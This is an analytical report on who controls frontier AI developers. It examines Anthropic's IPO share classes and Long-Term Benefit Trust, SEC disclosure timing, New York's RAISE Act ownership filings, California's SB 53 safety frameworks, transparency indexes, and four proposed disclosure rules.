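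Anthropic kept the trust agreement private. It disclosed that the agreement had "failsafe" provisions, which let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent, but not how large the supermajority had to be. Critics worried that investors could use the override as soon as the trust made an expensive decision. If the threshold was low, or if a few big investors held most of the votes, the trust might have no real power.

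Anthropic had explained in its announcement that the trust was an experiment, so the company needed a way to correct mistakes in its design. It had also said that the majority required for an override would rise as the trust gained power. This is a fair argument for having an override but a poor one for keeping the threshold secret, because the shareholders who might use the override could presumably find out the threshold.

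In 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked AI companies' safety commitments, ordered Anthropic's charter from Delaware. It set out the majorities needed for some changes to the trust's stock, with larger majorities required after the trust had gained its full powers. But the trust agreement, which Delaware doesn't keep a copy of, could contain other ways to change or dissolve the trust.

*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong on 7 October, is the best public account of the structure just before the listing. It examines the company's charter as amended in September. Holders of common stock elected two of the seven directors, Dario and Daniela Amodei. Investors with voting preferred stock elected one, Yasmin Razavi, and the trust elected four.

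But one of the trust's four seats was empty because Jay Kreps had resigned in May and the trust had not replaced him. The trust's directors therefore held three of the six filled seats. If the board split evenly, the charter let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break the tie unless he had a conflict of interest. Nobody could have learned from the charter alone that the trust was not using its right to a majority.

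The charter also relied on documents that outsiders couldn't get. According to loops, the charter referred to a private "Voting Agreement" that the trust seemed to have joined and that might restrict its choice of directors. Earlier versions required either 61% of the directors or the investors' director to approve certain decisions, which were listed in another private agreement.

loops found no provision in the charter letting other shareholders overrule the trust. They could convert its Class T stock into ordinary stock, but only with the trust's consent and a supermajority of several other classes. Any way of dismantling the trust without its consent therefore had to be in the trust agreement. loops urged Anthropic to publish both private agreements immediately, but said a delay of a month or two would not matter much if they were going to be released with the offering anyway. The trust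 agreement appeared 19 days later.

The September amendment included a reverse split of the trust's own stock, which turned 1,000 Class T shares into one on 17 September. People outside the company found this small change within three weeks, while xAI's much more important amendment went unnoticed for 473 days. More people were checking Anthropic's filings, partly because they knew the company was preparing to go public.

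### Confidential review

On 1 June 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the SEC. Under this procedure, SEC staff comment on the draft and the company revises it before anyone else can see it. The company can therefore correct mistakes in private, or abandon the offering without showing its accounts and contracts to rivals. Congress created the procedure for smaller companies in the JOBS Act of 2012, and SEC staff extended it to companies of any size in 2017.

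Under the SEC staff's policy, a company must publicly file its registration statement and the earlier confidential drafts at least 15 days before its road show, the meetings at which executives and bankers pitch the shares to investors. Anthropic filed publicly on 26 October, so its road show could begin no earlier than 10 November, nine days before trading started.

The 15 days are the least the public gets, but the private stage before them has no time limit. SpaceX filed publicly 49 days after its confidential draft, while Anthropic took 147 days. During those 147 days, Anthropic changed its charter and prepared to create a new controlling share for its founders.

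SEC staff check whether investors are getting the information that the rules require. They don't judge whether a voting structure is wise or protects a company's mission. The SEC publishes its staff's comment letters and the company's replies, but not until at least 20 business days after the registration takes effect. For Anthropic, that means mid-December 2026 at the earliest, about a month after the public bought the shares.

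### What a company may say before it files

The Securities Act prohibits a company from offering shares before it has publicly filed a registration statement, and a confidential draft doesn't count. The SEC reads "offer" broadly, so an enthusiastic interview about the company's future can qualify even if nobody mentions buying stock. If a company violates the rule, which lawyers call "gun-jumping", the SEC can delay the offering and buyers may be able to demand their money back. Shortly before Google's offering in 2004, *Playboy* published an interview with its founders, and Google dealt with the problem by adding the whole interview to its registration statement.

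Companies therefore rely on a few exceptions. Rule 135, which Anthropic cited in its notice of 1 June, allows a short announcement of a planned offering. The company may give its name, the kind and amount of securities, the expected timing and a brief statement of purpose. It may not name its underwriters or describe who will control the company.

Another exception covers factual business news of the kind the company already publishes for customers and others not being approached as investors. Anthropic kept making announcements about the trust during the confidential review. On 9 July Anthropic (2026) introduced Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, as a new trustee and described the trustees as independent and holding no equity in the company. In October it announced another trustee, the Harvard astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs. The public still could not read about the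 terms on which shareholders might overrule the trustees.

Big investors had better access than small ones. Since 2019, Rule 163B has let any company "test the waters" by discussing a possible offering with large institutions before it files. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, reported on 22 October that Anthropic had recently gathered stock-market investors to gauge their interest. Executives emphasised its technology and fast-growing revenue. Four days before the public filing, the trust's terms were still undisclosed, although the trust could appoint most of the board.

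The press had reported in August that Anthropic planned to give its founders extra votes. Confirming or explaining the plan would have been risky for Anthropic, because a statement about how the founders would protect the company after its listing could easily look like promotion of the shares. The public therefore had about two months to discuss the plan without an official text.

These restrictions partly excuse Anthropic's silence between June and October. An exception covers statements that don't mention the offering and are made more than 30 days before the public filing, but the company must try to stop them from circulating further during those last 30 days, so the exception doesn't suit a document meant to stay on a website. The restrictions don't explain why Anthropic didn't publish the trust agreement between September 2023 and early 2026, when the legal risk was far lower.

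### Five classes of stock

The public filing set out the following structure.

| Class | Main holders | Claim on profits | Votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | Yes | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote |
| N | Amazon, Google and other business partners, and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Yes | None, unless the law requires a vote |
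| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, with one share | No | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders, with one share | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | A few specified matters |

The "general vote" decides most shareholder questions, including the election of the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) warns against adding the trust's power to the founders' percentage, because the two apply to different votes.

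Class F can't lose its percentage of the vote through dilution. If Class A holders have 10 billion votes, the founders' Class F stock carries about 10.04 billion. If Anthropic then sells another billion Class A shares, the Class F total rises to about 11.04 billion. Class N stock generally becomes Class A when a partner sells it to an unrelated buyer, so a sale by Amazon would add voting shares, but these would dilute only the other Class A holders.

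The co-founders also don't need to keep much stock to keep their voting control. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth almost $20 billion at the offering price, and each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Lichtenberg calculated that a co-founder could give away 98% and still have a say over the Class F share. If all seven did so, they would own roughly 0.2% of Anthropic and still control 50.1% of the general vote. The Class F share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three co-founders for 90 days.

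Unequal voting stock is common among technology companies. Lichtenberg cited data showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. A trust with no financial interest that elects most of the board is much rarer. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that investors' advocates fear the trust and founders together leave public shareholders with little say. People who care mainly about the mission fear instead that the trust is too weak.

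Anthropic amended the prospectus three times in the next 22 days. On 17 November, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) still proposed to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78. A day later, Anthropic (2026) priced 980 million shares at $83. The cover's description of the voting structure barely changed over the same period. In one small edit, Anthropic changed when it would authorise Class E, from upon completing the offering to, in the November version, immediately beforehand, as with the founders' share.

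Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that the public offering came to 1.127 billion shares and $93.5 billion after the underwriters exercised their option to buy more. That is roughly 6% of the company. Seven chip and cloud companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of Class N stock in a private sale at the same price. Class N stock carries the same claim on profits as the public's shares but no general vote.

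### A vote on a director

The trust can elect and remove four of the seven directors without the founders or the public, though *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) notes that one of those four seats has an additional approval requirement.

The general vote fills the other three seats. If investors nominated a rival to Daniela Amodei and the rival received all 10 billion Class A votes, she would still win with 10.04 billion votes. The rival couldn't actually receive all the Class A votes, because the co-founders own some of those shares themselves.

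If a majority of the co-founders can't agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes generally split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. For example, if three co-founders support Amodei, three support the rival and one abstains, there is no majority. If Class A holders then vote 60% to 40% for the rival, the Class F votes split the same way and the rival wins.

This is the one situation in which public shareholders might choose a director, but they would not be the only voters. The seven co-founders' own Class A shares carry about 1.7 billion votes, or 17% of the total in this example. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, also votes the shares of two charities under irrevocable proxies, which became public with the registration statement. Those proxies could help his side in a close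 vote after a split among the founders.

### A vote on a merger

Delaware law usually requires the board, and then holders of a majority of the outstanding voting power, to approve a merger. At Anthropic, different people can block a merger at each step.

When all seven seats are filled, the trust's four directors form a majority and can stop a merger if they all oppose it. But if the other three directors support the deal, it needs only one vote from the trust's directors to pass. The trust can't order its directors to vote no, because they owe their duties to the company and its shareholders and must use their own judgement. It can remove a director it has lost confidence in, but it would need to do so before the board voted.

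At the second step, the Class F share has 50.1% of the votes, so a majority of the co-founders can approve or block the merger, whatever public stockholders want. Amazon and Google will normally have no vote because they hold their stock as Class N. By the prospectus's count, they together held 28% of the stock after the offering, and nearly all of it would presumably be worth more if a buyer paid a premium.

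A buyer would therefore have to persuade at least one of the trust's directors and most of the co-founders. This is strong protection against a hostile takeover, but weaker against a sale the founders want, since they would need only one of the trust's directors to agree.

Public shareholders who thought the price too low could sue, but a Delaware ruling in July 2026 made that harder. Shareholders of MPower Financing, a PBC whose two largest lenders had gained control of it, argued that the directors had failed in their duties. Directors who sell control of an ordinary Delaware company must generally seek the best price available, a rule known as *Revlon* after a 1986 case. The Court of Chancery held that PBC directors have no such duty and dismissed the complaint, according to Morrison Foerster's *Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Fiduciary Duties of PBC Directors* (2026).

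One bidder might offer $100 a share for Anthropic while another offers $90 with a binding promise to keep its safety research going. An ordinary company's directors would have trouble justifying the lower bid, but Anthropic's directors could accept it if they met the lenient test for balancing profit against the public benefit. The court left open whether judges should still look more closely than usual at how a public benefit corporation's board conducts a sale, so the directors would be wise to record their reasons. Shareholders might then obtain those records, but the public has no right to them.

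The same freedom could work against the mission. The directors might prefer the lower bidder for reasons other than safety and describe the choice as a balance of interests, and outsiders would have little chance of detecting this.

### A vote to change the trust

The direct way to weaken the trust is to amend the charter so that Class T elects fewer directors. The board would have to propose the amendment, and the trust's four directors could refuse. Even if they agreed, Delaware law would generally give Class T its own vote on such an amendment. The trust owns the only Class T share, so it could veto the change even if the founders voted their 50.1% in favor.

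An override written into the documents from the start can avoid that veto, because using it doesn't require an amendment. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees vote their stock with them. Popular AI similarly described Class E as stock that votes on specified protections. Critics had asked since 2023 who could remove the trust. If Mowshowitz's reading is right, the founders and staff can do so together, but neither the founders nor outside investors can do so alone.

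In one respect, this is better than the critics feared. Amazon and Google can't dismantle the trust to protect their investments, because they don't have the votes. The trust's survival depends instead on people who work at Anthropic, many of whom joined because of its mission and would be among the first to know if the founders were abandoning that mission.

Employees are not neutral, however, because they own stock or options and work for a company run by its founders. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned. If Anthropic's trust removed a popular chief executive, the staff might well side with the executive. Employees who join a competitor also lose their Class E stock, as Rijo reported, so some of the people best placed to criticise the company from outside would no longer have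 a vote.

The prospectus also provides for a future without Class T stock. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story carried by KSL, quoted Anthropic's aim to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions if the stock ceased to exist or someone with no commitment to the mission obtained it. But those provisions are easy to satisfy, and Anthropic created the trust because it didn't think they were enough.

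If the founders lose their share first, the trust becomes more powerful. Anthropic's board would then divide into three groups of similar size, each serving staggered three-year terms, so that a hostile shareholder couldn't replace every elected director at one meeting. Public shareholders would control the general vote for the first time, but the trust would still choose most of the board. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company at that point.

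### Who chooses the trustees

The trust has no authority over Anthropic's strategy or daily management, so its influence depends on which directors it appoints and what advice it gives. Existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote for one-year terms, with no limit on renewals.

Before appointing a new trustee, the trustees must notify the nominating and governance committee of Anthropic's board. As far as the published accounts show, the committee cannot veto the appointment. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on the committee. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", and Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board. The trust exists partly to check management, yet its power over the board allows a member of management to sit on the committee that hears about new trustees first.

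In the prospectus, Anthropic described the trustees as having expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The four trustees in October 2026 were the head of a global health organisation, the head of a security think tank, a former central banker and an astrophysicist. Mowshowitz concluded that the trust looked like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. This criticism seems to fit the trustees' careers, but trustees can take expert advice, and a central banker has some knowledge of restraining powerful institutions.

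A fifth trustee, the former California judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Trustees own no equity, but a trustee who hopes for a senior job at the company has another reason to please its managers. There is no evidence that this affected Cuéllar's decisions. A waiting period between the two roles would remove the doubt and burden Anthropic very little.

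### What became public, and what may stay hidden

Anthropic filed 33 exhibits with its registration statement, and some of them mattered more to outsiders than the prospectus did.

| Document or term | Before 26 October 2026 | From 26 October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Charter | Available from Delaware on request | Free in the SEC's database |
| Bylaws | Private | Public |
| Trust agreement | Private | Public |
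| Agreement on the founders' share | Press reports of a plan | Public |
| Investors' rights agreement | Private | Public |
| Chief executive's proxies for two charities | Private | Public |
| Financing agreements with Amazon, Google and Broadcom | Private | Public, with large parts blacked out |
| Revenue targets tied to Google's funding | Private | Still private |

The last row covers a contract term that bears on Anthropic's mission. Rijo reported that Google could make up to $30 billion of funding depend on Anthropic's revenue. If Anthropic delayed a powerful model because of a safety problem, it might miss a target and lose funding it needs for computing power. The public now knows that this pressure exists but can't judge how strong it is. It would hardly affect Anthropic's decisions if the company will easily pass the target, but it could affect them a great deal if meeting the target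 requires a major new product every few months.

Anthropic could black out the targets because it considered them immaterial to investors, but they could still matter to someone who wants to know how much a delay would cost.

Google has since bought about $10 billion of Class N stock in the private sale. Zinner reported that this purchase counted towards Google's existing commitment, reducing the amount Anthropic could request later from $20 billion to $10 billion. Anthropic received the first $10 billion without having to meet the conditions attached to the earlier financing.

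Since the listing, people who bought shares in the offering can sue Anthropic under Section 11 of the Securities Act over a material false statement in the registration statement. Unlike investors in a private funding round, they don't have to prove intent or recklessness. But Section 11 covers only whether statements were true when the registration took effect, so a later decision to weaken the trust wouldn't make the prospectus false.

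Anthropic must now report any charter amendment or change of control on Form 8-K and send shareholders a detailed statement before each annual meeting.

These rules cover the trust agreement less clearly than the charter. Anthropic filed the agreement as Exhibit 99.1, in the SEC's category for additional documents, and not with the charter and bylaws or among its material contracts. If the trustees and the company amended only the trust agreement, the reporting item for charter amendments wouldn't apply, but other items might. Lowering the threshold for overriding the trust would arguably be a material change to a contract or to the rights attached to Class T, and transferring the trust's power to someone else would look like a change of control. But a new rule on how trustees are paid or chosen could be important to the mission without clearly falling under any of these items. Anthropic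 could settle the question by promising to publish every amendment to the trust agreement when it takes effect.

### OpenAI's unpublished draft

OpenAI also submitted a confidential draft registration in June 2026. Unlike Anthropic, it postponed its listing and had not filed publicly by early December, so its draft had stayed private for longer than the 147 days that Anthropic's did.

Sending a draft to the SEC doesn't make OpenAI a reporting company, so its disclosure duties are the same as before June. If it cancels the offering, it may never have to publish the draft.

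If the offering goes ahead under the present policy, OpenAI will have to release all its confidential drafts along with the public version, at least 15 days before the road show. Outsiders could then compare the June 2026 text with the final one to see how OpenAI had revised its account of the Foundation's Class N rights or the safety committee's powers. By then, perhaps a year would have passed since the first revision.

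## New York's and California's rules, and voluntary standards

From 1 January 2027, a large AI developer that operates in New York must tell a state office who owns it. California has no such rule, but since January 2026 its law on advanced AI, SB 53, has required large developers to publish their safety procedures and justify any important change to them. Legislators wrote both laws mainly to prevent catastrophes, so the laws address control rights and contract terms only incidentally.

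New York's law is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025 and the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The final version is closer to California's SB 53. It also cut the maximum penalties the attorney general can seek by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

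### Who must file in New York

New York's ownership rule, section 1428 of the General Business Law (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026), applies to "large frontier developers". The Act defines these (in definitions also published by the State Senate) as developers that have trained or begun training a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

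Affiliates include companies under common control, so xAI's modest early revenue would not have exempted it while Musk also controlled SpaceX. But a start-up worth tens of billions of dollars would not have to file if it had no product on sale and no high-revenue affiliate.

The developer gives the office its names, addresses and three contacts. If the developer or its ultimate parent is private, the developer must also list everyone who beneficially owns at least 5% of it, and former owners of at least 5% from the previous five years. If the developer or its parent is publicly traded, the list covers only owners of 50% or more.

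The higher threshold for listed companies makes some sense, because their investors already report stakes above 5% to the SEC. But that federal rule covers only voting stock, and Amazon and Google hold large stakes in Anthropic that normally carry no vote. If Anthropic had stayed private, each would have appeared on the company's New York list as long as it owned at least 5%. Now neither will appear there or have to file a Schedule 13D for its non-voting shares.

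A developer must renew its statement every two years, or sooner if it transfers ownership of the model or if the information it reported changes materially. The section does not specify how many days a developer has to renew after a change. It also requires the owners' names but does not expressly require their percentages, so an investor's stake could grow from 6% to 45% without changing the list.

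The office can fill some of these gaps because the statement must contain "all the information required by the office". EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) identifies it as the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, part of the state's Department of Financial Services. Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that the office made its first full-time hire only in September 2026. It opened registration on 10 November, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Large developers will pay its running costs.

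### A thousand dollars a day

Suppose Larkspur, the invented developer, is private and files its first statement on time. A new investor buys 6% of the company on 1 March 2027, but Larkspur doesn't update its statement until 16 June 2028. That is a delay of 473 days, as long as it took the public to learn that xAI had dropped its benefit status. At $1,000 a day, Larkspur could owe $473,000. Even a developer with annual revenue of $500 million takes in that much in just over eight hours.

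Larkspur might pay less, because the office "may" impose the penalty after notice and a hearing but is not required to. The section also sets no deadline for renewal, so Larkspur could argue that the count should start some weeks after the purchase.

Larkspur might also pay more. Wiley's lawyers think the attorney general's penalties of $1 million and $3 million also cover an unfiled disclosure statement, which would bring the maximum for a first violation to $1.473 million. The Act applies those penalties to a developer that fails to "publish or transmit" a required document, while section 1428 uses the word "filed", so Larkspur could argue that they don't apply. The law firm Davis Polk mentions only the daily penalty in its account of disclosure statements.

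Section 1428 would not have required xAI to disclose the amendment it made, because the required information doesn't include a company's purpose or benefit status.

### What counts as an "interest"

The ownership lists depend on who "beneficially" owns an "interest" in the developer, and the Act defines neither term. How these terms are interpreted will hardly matter for most companies, but it determines whether Anthropic's list has any names on it.

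Anthropic's seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the general vote through one share that has no claim on profits, but together they own only about 9% of the company's value. If an interest means a share of that value, nobody reaches 50% and Anthropic could file an empty list. If it means votes, Anthropic must list the founders' holding company and might have to list the seven founders too, since the Act counts a "group of persons acting in concert" as a person.

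A good argument for counting votes is that federal securities rules treat someone who can direct how a share votes as its beneficial owner, and New York's legislators presumably knew that when they borrowed the phrase. But the federal test identifies who owns a given share, and doesn't provide a way to convert a single share with 50.1% of the votes into a percentage interest in a whole company.

Neither reading would clearly cover the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's directors but has no claim on profits and no part in the general vote. The OpenAI Foundation will presumably appear on OpenAI's list of current owners because of its large stake in ordinary shares. If it sold those shares but kept its Class N stock, it might drop off the list while still appointing the whole board.

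For xAI, the list may consist of one name, SpaceX.

The office could remove most of this doubt by requiring each developer to name anyone who holds half the votes on any matter or can appoint a majority of the directors. This would be a short addition to the form, and developers already have the information.

### Whether the public will see the lists

Section 1428 doesn't make clear whether the ownership lists will be public. The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed, and the section expressly excludes only their contact details from that publication. One could infer that legislators were content for the office to publish the rest, but a "list of large frontier developers" could equally be a list of company names.

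If the office publishes only the names, anyone can still request the statements under New York's freedom of information law. The RAISE Act exempts from that law safety-incident reports and assessments of the risk from a developer's internal use of its models, but not disclosure statements. A developer could object that releasing the list would seriously harm its competitive position. The harm would be hard to show if an investor has already announced its stake, and easier if the stake hasn't been made public.

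People will therefore probably be able to obtain the lists, though with some delay and argument. The office has the power to adopt further publication requirements, so it could also post them itself.

### What a safety framework must cover

California's SB 53 instead requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework", according to the text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The framework sets out how the developer manages catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The size thresholds for developers are the same as New York's.

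One of the ten required topics is "internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes", which concerns who inside the company makes sure that staff follow the safety procedures. A developer could cover this topic by naming a responsible executive and a review committee, without explaining who appoints the directors or who could abolish the committee.

A developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version within 30 days, with "a justification for that modification". Requiring a reason is rare. Nevada didn't require xAI to give one when the company amended its charter, and a charity doesn't have to give one when it reports new bylaws on its tax return.

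If Larkspur's framework states that its safety committee can veto any model release, and the directors remove the veto on 1 March, Larkspur must publish the change and its reasons by 31 March. If Larkspur keeps the old text but ignores the veto in practice, it violates the duty to comply with its own framework. It may also violate a ban on materially misleading statements about that compliance. Unlike federal securities fraud, this ban doesn't require a connection to a purchase or sale of securities.

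Now suppose the framework stated only that "a senior committee oversees releases". Larkspur could remove the veto without changing the framework's text, so it would have nothing to publish. The 30-day rule therefore gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks. SB 53 also doesn't define "material modification", as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) pointed out, so a developer is the first to judge whether its own change is important enough to explain.

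Developers can redact a framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must normally describe what kind of information they removed and why. That is more than the SEC requires of a company that redacts part of a contract.

New York copied California's framework rules nearly word for word, including the 30-day deadline. The two states' frameworks differ slightly, although Morrison Foerster calls them identical. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one, so a statement of principle might satisfy California's rules but not New York's.

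Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored SB 53 against ten principles, including governance and accountability, and called it "foundational but limited". The scores don't prove much because the principles come from a single framework, but the analysis raises a fair question about whether disclosure is enough when the risk is a catastrophe.

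Unlike New York's RAISE Act, SB 53 protects certain employees who report safety concerns. An employee who learned of an unannounced change, such as the committee losing its veto, might be able to tell California's attorney general, although the public couldn't obtain the employee's report through a records request.

### Contracts and voting agreements

Neither state's law requires a developer to disclose its contracts with partners or its shareholders' voting agreements. New York comes closest on voting agreements because its law addresses people acting in concert. If four funds each own 3% of Larkspur and agree to vote together, Larkspur might have to list them as a single owner of 12%. The list would show that the group existed, but not what its members had agreed to.

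The closest rule to contract disclosure in both states requires developers to publish a report with each new model, including any "generally applicable restrictions or conditions" on its use. If a developer dropped a ban on surveillance for all its customers, a careful reader could notice the change in the next model's report. Terms negotiated with one customer, such as those that Anthropic and OpenAI discussed with the Pentagon, aren't generally applicable, so the reports need not include them.

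| Change | New York ownership statement | Safety framework in either state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A new investor buys 6% of a private developer | Renewal required, with no fixed deadline | Not covered |
| xAI drops its benefit status | Not covered | Not covered |
| Investors agree to vote together | The group may appear, without the terms | Not covered |
| Microsoft and OpenAI rewrite the AGI clause | Not covered | Not covered |
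| A safety committee loses a veto that the framework describes | Not covered | New text and reasons within 30 days |

### What developers publish by choice

Voluntary disclosure could fill these gaps, and safety frameworks offer a precedent. Both legislatures noted in their laws that the major developers were already publishing these frameworks, but that the information was inconsistent. The laws made publication mandatory. Developers have no similar practice of publishing governing documents, most of which are public only because a law or regulator required it.

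| Developer | What outsiders can read | Why they can read it | What remains private |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Its agreement with California's attorney general; the PBC's charter, on request | The attorney general and Delaware's records | The safety committee's contract and the resolution on its powers |
| Anthropic | Charter, bylaws, trust agreement and the agreement on the founders' share | SEC rules for share offerings | Revenue targets tied to Google's funding |
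| xAI | SpaceX's charter and bylaws; xAI's own charter, on request | SEC rules and state records | Agreements within the SpaceX group |
| Microsoft, Google and Meta | The parent company's charter, bylaws and governance guidelines | Mostly SEC rules | Many terms of their AI partnerships |

The governance guidelines in the last row are partly voluntary, but they cover matters such as how often the board meets. OpenAI's excerpts from its Pentagon contract are a better example of a developer choosing to publish something that mattered to its mission.

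### What the scorecards measure

Rankings might give developers a reason to publish more. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, issues an AI Safety Index twice a year. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reports that seven experts graded nine companies for the summer 2026 edition, and that Anthropic came first in five of the six areas, including governance.

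The index came out in July, more than three months before Anthropic published its trust agreement. So a company could lead a governance ranking before the public could read how its main governance safeguard could be overridden. The ranking could still be right, because the experts were comparing Anthropic with its competitors, some of which had no comparable safeguard. But a high governance rank is weak evidence that outsiders can check who controls a company.

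The same review found that leading companies had quietly backed away from some of their safety protocols, as WKNO's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported. Scorecards are good at catching this sort of change because reviewers compare a company's promises from one edition to the next, which they can do only when both versions of those promises are public.

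The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores what companies disclose about their models, such as the training data, computing power and effects on users. It gives no separate score for disclosing who controls a developer, so a developer could score full marks and still keep its shareholder agreement secret. In the December 2025 edition, the average score was about 41 out of 100, with IBM at 95 and xAI at 14.

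The *OpenAI Report Card* grades control and concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. It covers only OpenAI, and it could be specific mainly because California had published the agreement containing OpenAI's promises. For most other developers, there is no such document to grade against.

### Federal commitments and bills

The federal government hasn't filled the gap either. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Under the first deadlines, reported in Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. None of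 these steps requires companies to give notice of a change of control. An auditor might well notice that a safety committee had lost its powers, but would normally report this to the company.

In December, Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compared the three main proposals on advanced AI from members of Congress: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Their central provisions concern what models can do and don't require notice of a new owner, a rewritten charter or an amended contract. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might hear of such changes informally.

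None of the three would override stronger state laws, so New York could keep its ownership statement. A more immediate threat to it is Executive Order 14365, which Trump issued about a week before Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act. Davis Polk notes that the order contemplates lawsuits against states over AI laws the administration considers excessive.

### Four possible rules

The following four rules are simplified versions of models that critics and legislators could borrow. They apply to developers above New York's $500 million revenue threshold. The table shows the likely result in five earlier cases if each rule had been in force at the time and had covered the developer.

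| Case | Publish charter changes promptly | Notify a regulator first | File event reports | Publish redacted mission clauses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| xAI drops its benefit status, 2024 | Public within days | Regulator knows in advance | Public within days | No effect |
| Microsoft and OpenAI add a profit test for AGI, 2023 | No effect | Only if the rule covers contracts | Probably public, perhaps without the test | Public |
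| Anthropic creates its trust, 2023 | New share class public; trust agreement still private | Regulator knows in advance | Summary public | Public only if the rule covers trusts |
| Altman owns OpenAI's Startup Fund, 2021 to 2024 | No effect | No effect | Doubtful | No effect |
| OpenAI agrees military terms, 2026 | No effect | Only if the rule covers contracts | Possibly exempt as ordinary business | Public, except classified parts |

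Publishing charter changes promptly would burden developers the least. A developer would post its amended charter on its website, with the changes marked, within four business days of filing it. The company would lose no legal secrecy, because the state already holds the document, and the work would take perhaps an hour of a lawyer's time. The company would face a small commercial disadvantage, because a private company's charter often gives the price of its newest shares, and competitors would see it sooner.

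The larger risk is that developers would move important terms out of the charter and into private agreements. Anthropic's charter already referred to a voting agreement that outsiders couldn't read. The rule would work better if it also covered bylaws and any agreement the charter relies on, but then companies would have to publish information that is now private, and their investors would resist.

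**Prior notice to a regulator** would extend to other developers a requirement like OpenAI's 21-day notice to California. It's most useful when the regulator can act on the information. The attorneys general could have gone to court over OpenAI's restructuring because a charity's assets were at stake. No charity was involved in xAI's case, so a regulator with three weeks' notice might have been unable to stop a lawful amendment, and the public could still have learned nothing about it.

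It also causes the most delay. A developer that is short of money may not be able to wait three weeks before giving a new investor a veto, and a competing offer could expire in the meantime. The regulator would need staff who understand corporate finance, and New York's office has barely begun hiring. A company in a dispute like Anthropic's with the Pentagon would also have good reason to fear giving officials early warning of its plans and a chance to interfere with them.

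**Event reports by large private developers** would work like Form 8-K and cover the widest range of changes, including new controllers, amended charters and major contracts. For instance, OpenAI would have had to report Microsoft's second investment within days, whereas Microsoft took about 22 months to reveal it.

The SEC's form would need changes to suit private companies. A private developer doesn't file quarterly or annual reports, where it could later attach the full contract, so the public would see only a summary unless the developer were separately required to publish the contract. The test of materiality would also have to include the developer's mission, or a company could leave out a safety clause that investors don't care about.

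Disclosure would place a considerable burden on developers. They would need lawyers to assess each event by a deadline, they could face lawsuits over mistakes, and competitors would learn who supplies their computing power and for how long. The burden would be greatest for a company just above the threshold. Larkspur, with revenue of $510 million, might need much the same legal team as OpenAI, whose revenue is many times larger.

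Under **publication of redacted mission clauses**, a developer would publish any contract clause with an investor, customer or partner that affects whether it can keep to its stated purpose, with prices and technical details blacked out. Under this practice, the public could have read the original definition of AGI in 2019, the profit test in 2023, and the restriction on releasing open models before OpenAI announced that it no longer applied. Publishing clauses needn't take long, since OpenAI published excerpts from its Pentagon agreement within about a day.

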